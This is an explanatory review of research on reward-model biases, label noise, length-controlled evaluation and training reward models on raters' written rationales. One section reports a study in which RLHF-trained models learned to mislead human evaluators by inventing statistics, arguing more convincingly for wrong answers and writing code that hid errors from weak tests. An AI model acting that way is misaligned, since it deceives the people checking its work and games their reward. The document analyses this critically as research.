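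Of the datasets compared, WebGPT had the labels with the weakest tendency to favour longer responses, but the reward model trained on them had the strongest correlation between length and score. That model agreed with the labels on only 61.5% of pairs, and its predictions for most training pairs were close to 50–50. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy for a reward model to learn, so it can dominate the scores when the other reasons for a choice are hard to detect.

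Singhal and colleagues tried removing preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked best on Stack, where the assistant's responses shrank to 148 tokens and automated judges preferred them to those of the ordinary trained assistant 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the labels doesn't guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

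The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat the original one in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the assistant trained with the reward model (58%). They concluded that most of the apparent improvement could come from optimizing length.

Length alone cannot explain those wins. Responses from the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the original model, their picks averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged padding and led to more descriptive answers. Language models simulating human raters judged all these comparisons, so the percentages don't show what people would have preferred.

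### Inherited and added bias

A reward model that favours lists may only reflect the taste of people who like lists. To separate this inherited bias from bias added by training, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gave people and models the same pairs of altered responses. For each of five properties (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), GPT-4o rewrote responses to 100 questions to add the property, then rewrote those versions to remove it, so that both responses in a pair were rewrites. Three people, four reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair.

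If people choose the altered version 50% of the time and a reward model chooses it 70% of the time, the model's extra bias is 20 percentage points. Across the five properties, the reward models differed from people by an average of 20.5 points, in either direction.

The reward models chose the version with a list about as often as people did, so they seem to have inherited that bias. They did not choose the flattering version more often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time, but the commercial judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did.

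In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training labels, when only one response used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a much weaker tendency than for structure (65.5%). Technical terms may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, such as expert knowledge. If a reward model learns to reward the terms themselves, it will favour a rewrite that adds only jargon, even if no rater liked jargon.

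This explanation is tentative because the people who judged the altered pairs had not produced the training labels, and they may have liked jargon less than the people who did. They could also call a tie, which by the paper's definition counts as not choosing the altered version. If they called 20 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, they would have chosen the altered version 40% of the time, and a model that chose it half the time would seem biased by 10 percentage points.

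The paper's other main result is that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This figure mixes bias with ordinary disagreement. Two judges who each independently choose the flattering response half the time will disagree on 50% of pairs, even though neither favours flattery more than the other. The reward models disagreed with people on about 40% of the flattery pairs, though both chose flattering responses at similar rates.

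The researchers tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the response with the unwanted property was the rejected one. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred responses with these properties fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The models disagreed with people less often about jargon, vagueness and length, but more often about structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did, and the extra training pushed them away from both anyway.

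### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Some bias can arise even when the labels contain no pattern to learn. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the training pairs. These swaps were separate from those in the choice-blindness experiment with people.

For a model with 86 million parameters, the average difference between the winner's and loser's scores halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong; for one with 2 billion, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy on a clean test set fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy could miss the damage.

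Smaller score differences are what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, though. If a response wins 75% of the time, its score should be ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 higher than the other's. Swapping 23% of the labels lowers its share of wins to

0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 63.5%,

which corresponds to a difference of only 0.55. The better response still has the higher score, so a developer who picks the top-scoring response loses nothing from this shrinkage alone.

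But the rankings changed too. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses. The benefit over a random choice shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, even though the scores of the chosen responses kept rising. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the results, so this test could not reveal any bias already in those labels.

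The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were randomly swapped. Random swaps weaken any preference for length in the labels, so the increase must come from how the model learns. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information about which responses people prefer, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (rank correlation 0.39). That bias cannot come from the raters, though a different model trained on random labels might not favor longer responses.

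Wu also swapped labels selectively. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest differences did far less damage. So if raters tend to make the same kind of mistake on close pairs, the overall error rate may understate the harm from their mistakes.

### Correcting an automated judge for length

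Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished assistants, and a judge's preference for length can distort the ranking. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not control for length because people in the data they had examined showed a similar preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit the judge's preference. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

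Like Arena's style control of human votes, their correction is a logistic regression. It predicts the judge's choice as

P(model wins) = σ(model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request),

where the "model" term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the "request" term represents how hard the request is for the baseline. The function tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as 0.995. An answer three times as far ahead in length therefore gets only about a third more credit. This is closer than Arena's version to how Yang and colleagues' lawyers seemed to respond to length.

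Dubois and colleagues calculated the corrected win rate by setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all requests. With this correction, the detailed answers won 51.6% of the time and the concise ones 41.9%. The concise answers may still do worse because they leave out useful material, which the regression doesn't measure.

Among 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). The increase is slightly surprising, since Arena's voters favour longer answers too. The automated judge may have favoured length more than the voters did, or some developers may have optimized their models for AlpacaEval. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits the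 second explanation.

Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may focus on surface features over qualities such as factual accuracy. The corrected judge's correlation of 0.98 with Arena rankings means that it ranks models much as voters do, not that the top models make fewer errors. The correction changes only the ranking, so assistants keep writing as they did before unless developers use a similar correction during training.

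### Assertiveness in Llama 2 and Command

If raters give higher scores to assertive responses, training on those scores could make assistants more assertive. To look for signs of this, Hosking and colleagues compared average quality and assertiveness ratings for several models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models, while Command 52B tended to be the least assertive.

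Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores, while Meta trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hosking and colleagues suggest that this method may have increased assertiveness more than quality.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. Both had learned from human preferences, so it also cannot show how a model behaves without that training. Other parts of Llama 2's training may have made it less assertive on some topics. Its answer to a question about how to make sloe gin contained a warning that this "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and no recipe. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose model looked better in the comparison.

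Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. Fact-checking the responses would show whether greater accuracy justified any increase in assertiveness.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers could check the human evaluators' judgments because they knew the correct answers and had tests for each program.

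The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and didn't know whether a response was produced before or after training. They only had to judge whether it was correct, and they earned more when they were right.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
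|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct responses barely changed. The last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed cannot explain the increase.

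These evaluators had to judge only correctness, so they had no reason to excuse an error in a response whose style they liked. They approved more wrong responses because the errors had become harder to notice.

The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

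Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for truly correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is less direct evidence about preference labels, because no reward model was trained on human choices. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, after a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as well as evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). The result therefore shows what can happen when a reward misses the same errors as the people who check the work.

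Time pressure probably contributed to the question-answering results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Evaluators often had to rely on the model's argument, and might have caught more errors with time to read the whole passage. The programmers had more time and could run the code, but they also approved more wrong responses after the model was trained. There were only ten of them, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, so the size of the effect may differ in today's assistants.

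## Adding raters' written reasons to reward training

Reward models trained on labels alone can reward length or jargon, because a label records which response a rater preferred but not why. Raters have written down their reasons for tens of thousands of choices, and developers could use these reasons to train reward models to favor the properties raters had in mind. But some reasons are false or incomplete. Wu's participants gave specific reasons for choices they had not made. The harm these reasons do depends on how developers use them.

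### Four ways to train on a rationale

In the formulas below, x is the prompt, v is the verdict on responses A and B, and t is the text of the rationale. P(v | x, A, B) is the probability a model assigns to the verdict given the prompt and both responses.

Developers can train a model to write the rationale as output before it gives its verdict. Researchers call this a generative reward model, and training it lowers

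−log P(t | x, A, B) − log P(v | x, A, B, t).

The second term includes t because the model has already written a reason by the time it reaches the verdict.

The rationale can instead serve as a side task. The model scores responses in the usual way but also learns to predict the rater's explanation once it knows which response won. Training lowers

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) − γ log P(t | x, winner, loser),

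where γ sets how much the explanation counts. The finished model doesn't have to write an explanation when it scores a response.

As an input, the rationale sits alongside the prompt and the responses, and the model only has to predict the verdict. The loss is

−log P(v | x, A, B, t).

New responses come without a rater's reason, so developers must either supply a machine-written one or get the reward model to work without one.

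The rationale can also act as a constraint. If the rater mentions accuracy, only properties related to accuracy may explain the label. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a restricted score,

−log σ(r_t(winner) − r_t(loser)),

where r_t ignores, or at least plays down, everything unrelated to the reason.

### One pair with a false reason

Suppose the log-odds that a response wins equal its lead in accuracy plus its lead in length. Response B is one unit less accurate than A and two units longer, so its log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1 and it wins σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time. A rater picks B and writes that it is "more accurate".

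Take a simple reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for length, both at zero before training. With a step size of 1, a label for B changes each weight by

(1 − predicted chance that B wins) × (B's lead in that property).

The untrained model predicts 50%, so the label alone lowers the accuracy weight by 0.5 and raises the length weight by 1. The accuracy weight moves in the wrong direction, but labels on other pairs correct this. With enough varied pairs, both weights settle near their true value of 1.

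If the rationale is an output, training makes the model more likely to write "B is more accurate" and then pick B. Across the dataset, the model also learns that raters nearly always choose the response they call more accurate. If it then got better at judging accuracy, it would write "A is more accurate" and pick A. Raters usually pick B on pairs like this one, so the model has to repeat their mistake to predict their choice.

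If predicting the rationale is a side task, the label still has a direct effect of −0.5 on accuracy and +1 on length. The rationale affects the scores only through the parts of the network that both tasks use. Length predicts the word "accurate" in this pair, so training may strengthen an internal feature that responds to length.

If the rationale is an input, the model can predict the verdict from the rater's words without using the responses. If the words "B is more accurate" have a weight of 4, the model predicts B with probability σ(4) ≈ 98%, and training on the label lowers the accuracy weight by only 0.02 and raises the length weight by 0.04. The model learns almost nothing about the responses and is of little use when there are no rationales.

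The constraint does the most harm here. It allows only accuracy to explain why B won, and B is less accurate, so the accuracy weight falls to −0.5 while the length weight stays at zero. If every pair were like this one, the accuracy weight would settle at −1, and the model would reward inaccuracy. In a real network, the constraint applies to a learned representation of "accurate". If that representation treats long answers as accurate, the model will reward length instead.

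Even a true reason can mislead if it is incomplete. If the rater had written that B was "more detailed", the constraint would leave the accuracy weight alone and raise the length weight. Over many such pairs, the length weight would settle at 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 = 1 reproduces the 73%. That is half its true value, because the model cannot account for the lower accuracy that B's length had to offset.

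### Training on raters' own words

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference data to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to reproduce a rater's explanation and then name the better response in a sentence. Paid raters had written these explanations of their own choices. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known.

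| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Full rationales, one per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Full rationales, up to three per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Sentence naming the winner | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
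| Best scalar model | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The model that learned only the verdict scored 90.0%, compared with 88.1% for the one that also learned the rationales. The model trained on the sentence naming the winner doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing reasons, since about half of those sentences contain the word "because".

The scalar model, which gives each response a single score, had several advantages besides the absence of rationales. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on the preference labels scored 91.5%, 1.5 points more than the verdict-only model. Giving more weight to pairs with a strong preference raised this to 92.7%. The remaining 1.4 points came from starting with a model trained on helpfulness ratings and then extrapolating the change in its weights. Removing the rationales therefore accounts for only 1.9 points of the six-point gap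 between 88.1% and 94.1%.

The pattern across categories suggests that the 1.9-point drop had other causes, though false reasons could explain it. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points on maths and code, 2.2 on safety and 1.7 on chat, but rose by 2.2 on hard chat. Wang and colleagues consider hard chat the closest match to their training data, since it also involves telling great answers from good ones. If false reasons were the main problem, they would probably have lowered accuracy there too.

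The model trained on up to three rationales per pair scored slightly below the original Llama on maths and code. The rationales average about 100 words and mostly discuss general questions. A model that imitates them may learn to give a short opinion on a calculation instead of working through it.

The loss also gives equal weight to every word fragment of the rationale, although a single digit ("Response 1" or "Response 2") gives the verdict. The model may therefore spend much of its training learning how raters write. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses in writing is harder than scoring each one, and that the model may find better reasons for the verdict on its own than in human explanations. They also note that they had only about 6,600 pairs and that the explanations had no fixed format.

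Using three rationales per pair instead of one raised the overall score by 2.0 points, almost entirely through gains on hard chat. This fits the view that the dataset was too small. However, small differences between the models may be unreliable, because the researchers tested several saved versions of each on RewardBench and reported the best.

To test whether false reasons caused the drop, one could fact-check the rationales and train two models on equal numbers of pairs, one using only rationales that passed and the other using a random selection. The pairs in the two groups should be similar in topic and difficulty. If the first model did no better, false reasons probably did not cause the drop.

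### Rewarding a model for finding the same reasons

Developers can let a model write its own reasons and reward it when these match a rater's, instead of having it copy the rater's wording. Two teams at Alibaba did this in early 2026 with rationales from Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Paid raters, including specialists in science and code, wrote those rationales.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, first measured how often models reach the right verdict without the right reasons. A model can often guess correctly because there are only two possible verdicts. They judged the critique flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

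"Flawed" here means that the critique did not match the rater's main points closely enough, so a correct critique could count as flawed if the rater had noticed something else. Of 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini judged 45 correctly when it compared them with the rater's main points, and 36 when it did not have the rater's reasons. Human reasons seem to help in evaluating a model's reasoning, although the sample is small.

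During training, a wrong verdict earned 0 and a right one earned 1, plus a bonus λ if the model's main points were similar enough to the rater's. Most preference datasets don't include written reasons, so the researchers also trained a second model to estimate the bonus for pairs without them. They kept updating this second model because the critiques changed during training.

The paper reports that the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%. The seven scores it lists for the trained model average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than the reported 3.2. All seven scores improved. The researchers then used the reward models to train assistants. Averaged over four automated judges, the assistant trained with the bonus won 52.3% of comparisons, the one trained without it won 39.4%, and the rest were ties. The assistant trained with the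 bonus also wrote shorter responses, so padding cannot explain its advantage.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the match between raters' and reward models' reasons in more detail. They had GPT-5 split each rater's rationale into separate points and drop generic or repeated ones. The reward model listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched them to the rater's points, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the rater's points that the reward model's reasons match, with partial credit for partial matches.

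In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called "Tips". The expert preferred response B because A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, but also noted that B omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3-mini also picked B, partly for its emoji and for a heading that labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters, but its reasons matched none of the expert's four points. The larger o3 checked the length and the name, and its reasons matched three.

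The 19 language models tested reached at most about 40% consistency. The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its aims from its developers, but a model could produce these results without any such intent. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because two experts judging the same pair might give quite different reasons. If a second expert recovered only half of the first one's points, a model at 40% would be close to human agreement.

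For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied a score for the reasons by 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. The reasons score also depends on order. If a rater made two points, and the first and third items on the model's list match them, the score is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83,

because one of the first item and two of the first three items are matches. Putting the matching reasons first and second would earn 1.

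| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 37.2% | 25.3% |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences between responses and avoid style bias, and JudgeBench uses difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The gains on both benchmarks are some of the best evidence that raters' written reasons contain useful information beyond their labels.

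Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% in verdict-only training, but fell to 0.05% when the reward also covered reasons. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Before training, consistency was 25.1% on the HelpSteer3 data and 23.9% on creative writing. Training with reasons raised the creative writing figure by only 1.4 points, so what the model learned about good reasons transferred poorly to questions of taste.

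Neither reward depends on whether the rater's reason is true. In the earlier example, where the rater picked B and wrongly called it more accurate, the two rewards would be as follows:

| Model's reason and verdict | Reward with a bonus | Reward by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| "B is more accurate", picks B | 1 + λ | 1 |
| "B is longer", picks B | 1 | 0 |
| "A is more accurate", picks A | 0 | 0 |

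The false reason earns the most under both rewards. Under multiplication, the model gets no reward for correctly identifying length as the cause. GPT-5 would probably have dropped a claim as vague as "more accurate", but it could have kept a specific false claim, such as a wrong date that the rater believed. Wang, Liu and colleagues manually checked that the points reflected what raters had written, but this doesn't show that the raters were right.

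### Explanations written by language models

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tested rationales as a side task, but small language models, not people, wrote them to explain why one response had won. In most experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales and was then trained on them. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the labels were also based on a model's ratings, in this case GPT-4's.

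They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. The score of a response is

β · log(its probability under the assistant / its probability under the starting model),

where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to the starting model. These scores go into the usual Bradley–Terry loss, to which the researchers added −γ log P(explanation).

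On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of around 60% against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. The explanations also reduced average response length from 2,021 to 364 on Orca and from 2,066 to 1,299 on UltraFeedback. Exact-match accuracy on trivia questions was slightly higher with explanations, at 35.7% against 34.9% for the Orca models and 33.1% against 31.5% for the UltraFeedback models.

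Just and colleagues observed that responses became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness, so the effect on length may depend on the preferences of the people who write the explanations. In PRISM, more participants praised detail than brevity, so explanations from people like them might have made the responses longer. Training on short explanations could also make an assistant write less, regardless of their content.

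In another test, the researchers shuffled detailed explanations among the pairs so that none matched its own pair. The resulting assistant won less than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the original explanations. When they reversed the meaning of more general explanations, the assistant won 10% and lost 87%. Bad explanations can do serious damage, but only a comparison between the shuffled version and ordinary DPO would show whether irrelevant explanations are worse than none.

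Explanations that cited general qualities such as clarity and directness led to faster improvement than detailed explanations. Just and colleagues suggest that general qualities are easier to learn because they recur across many pairs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the assistant a generally better style, which a short set of written guidelines could also do.

They also offer a mathematical argument for why rationales should reduce the amount of data needed. For a model that receives the rationale as input, the gap between its average loss on training data and on new data is at most

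√(2s²(I + δ + η) / n),

where n is the number of pairs and s describes how much the loss varies. I is the information that the trained model contains about the labels, δ limits what it takes from the prompts and responses beyond that, and η limits the information in the rationale that the label doesn't already contain.

The bound is tightest when η is small, but a rationale with a small η contains little information beyond which response won. That choice carries at most one bit, so when η is close to zero, the rationale carries at most about one bit too. Real explanations contain much more, so the bound is loose. The argument is also about rationales used as input, while the experiments used them as a side task, so it doesn't explain the measured gains.

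### Limiting the features that can explain a choice

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used reasons to constrain reward models for agents that carry out sequences of actions. The reasons were phrases such as "avoids collisions" or "completes the task faster". Their method represents each reason as a direction in feature space and trains the reward model to score behaviour mainly by how far it goes in that direction.

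In the example with A and B, the difference between the responses is (−1, 2), with accuracy first and length second. If the reason points in the direction (1, 0), the projection keeps (−1, 0) and removes the difference in length.

The same direction can be reused in any task where the same reason applies. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when conditions differed from those in training, and agents that performed up to twice as well in new tasks. The labels alone did not show whether the agent should, for example, avoid collisions or just prefer a part of the room where collisions had been rare.

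Raters can usually see whether an agent hit something, so a stated reason of this kind is likely to be true. A rater who calls a chatbot's medical answer "more accurate" may well be wrong, and then the constraint removes the feature that explains the choice. The method looks more promising for visible qualities, such as following a word limit, than for facts that raters have not checked.

### Correcting the label or keeping it

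When a rater's reason conflicts with her label, a developer can trust the reason and correct the label. In the example, the rater named accuracy as her criterion and a fact-check shows that A is more accurate, so the developer records A as the winner. Alternatively, the developer can keep B as the winner and treat the reason as an incomplete account of the choice.

Keeping the label is clearly better for predicting what raters will choose. Raters choose B in 73% of such pairs, so a reward model that always preferred A would be right in only 27% of them.

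A developer may care more about what raters would choose if they knew the facts. Suppose that 40% of those who picked B would switch to A after seeing the error, and that nobody would switch from A to B. B's share would then fall to

0.73 × 0.6 ≈ 44%.

A would be the slight favourite, with log-odds of about 0.25. Keeping every label overrates B, and correcting every label greatly overrates A. The developer can estimate the 40% by showing a sample of raters the error and asking them to choose again, then adjust the rest of the labels to match.

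A rationale that mentions accuracy contributes to such a correction mainly by identifying pairs worth checking. The fact-check finds the error, and the second choice shows how much the rater minds it. Wu's experiment is a good reason not to rely on the rationale alone. Some statements do help explain choices, though. PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, so a request for brevity deserves more trust than a general claim about accuracy.

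If a rater writes that a story is more moving, there is no fact to check, so keeping the label is safer, especially if people can't fully put into words what they liked.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated the portion of people's shared preferences that written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million real-world judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including story upvotes, decisions on academic papers and accepted programming changes. The judgments did not include ratings of AI responses.

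The criteria came from language-model methods that looked for patterns in the texts and labels, not from the people who made the judgments. The researchers turned these criteria, such as "misdirection" for jokes, into computer programs or instructions for an automated judge. They then compared a model given only the resulting scores with a full model that was also given the texts.

They measured each model's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

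(AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share was 57%. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85%, compared with 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

The researchers tried to rule out explanations other than unstated taste by estimating how much undiscovered criteria could add, improving the instructions, testing stronger judges and removing influences they considered spurious. The estimate for stories is still sensitive to the last step. Removing 70 spurious properties lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, bringing it closer to 0.73. If it fell to 0.73, the criteria would capture about 72% of the preference, leaving 28% unstated rather than 43%.

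Length was one of the properties researchers could control for in this way. A preference for length is easy to put into words, even if a rater never mentions it. Two annotators read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They mostly noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, which they could name but often found hard to describe further. A rationale that calls a story "original" may therefore be true and complete as far as the rater can tell, yet provide little information about which features a reward model should score highly.

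Relying on criteria alone can lead to worse choices. When choosing among several texts, such as answers to the same question, the full model matched people's choice more often than the criteria model did in 13 of 16 tasks. For story upvotes, the difference was 6.1 percentage points.

Spangher and colleagues also argue that selecting for stated criteria loses some of the unstated preference. They used both models to rank the same pools of stories and answers, most of them machine-written. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting with the criteria model therefore lost more of what the other model rewards than selecting with the full model did.

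This is weaker evidence than the results on human texts, because nobody judged the generated texts and the researchers did not train an assistant on either model. Part of the asymmetry comes from the setup, since the full model could read the criteria scores as well as the text. The result is consistent with the concern about rationales but doesn't measure how much an assistant would lose.

Raters' rationales could capture more than these general criteria because they discuss a specific pair, but they could also capture less because raters write only a few sentences. Criteria did worst on votes by large communities and best on selections by experts. If the same holds for AI responses, rationales would be a worse substitute for labels on Arena than in data from specialists. The multiplicative reward seems especially risky for creative writing, since a model that makes the right choice for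 reasons nobody wrote down would score zero.

### Checks before using rationales

A developer can start by fact-checking a sample of rationales that make checkable claims, then comparing error rates between pairs where the winner was shorter and pairs where it was longer. Suppose raters call the winner more accurate in 200 pairs, and are wrong in 5 of the 100 where it was shorter and 25 of the 100 where it was longer. Their use of "accurate" then partly reflects length, and a constraint based on it would reintroduce the length bias.

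Before using rationales as an input, the developer should also test how well the rationales alone predict the verdict. To do this, the developer can remove sentences that name the winner, replace "Response 1" and "Response 2" with neutral labels, and train a small model on the remaining text, without the responses. If this model still predicts most verdicts, for instance from the order in which raters discuss the responses, a reward model could do the same and learn little about quality.

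A developer can test whether the content of rationales matters by shuffling them between pairs, as Just and colleagues did. The developer should shuffle only between pairs where the same side won, so that each rationale still favors the preferred response. The developer should also train on labels alone, with the same pairs and amount of training. If the original rationales do no better than shuffled ones, any gain over labels alone must come from something other than the reasons, such as extra practice at writing comparisons.

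A developer can test the finished reward model by adding a factual error to one copy of a response and padding to another, then measuring how each score changes. This test is more informative than benchmark accuracy alone, because the benchmark may share the raters' preferences. If the true weights are 1 and 1, as in the example, a one-unit error should lower the score by 1 and two units of padding should raise it by 2. For a developer who wants accuracy, rationales have helped if the penalty for the error is larger relative to the reward for padding than it is in a model trained on labels alone.

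To find out what raters' written reasons leave out, the developer can turn the most common reasons into criteria, score the responses on them, and compare how well these scores and a model that reads the full text predict the preference labels. Adding length and formatting to the criteria shows whether they account for the difference. Suppose the criteria alone reach an AUC of 0.65 and the full-text model reaches 0.75. If adding length to the criteria raises their AUC to 0.74, raters mostly left out length, and the developer can decide whether to correct for it. If adding length raises it only to 0.66, the reasons leave out something less obvious, and the labels should keep most of the influence on training.
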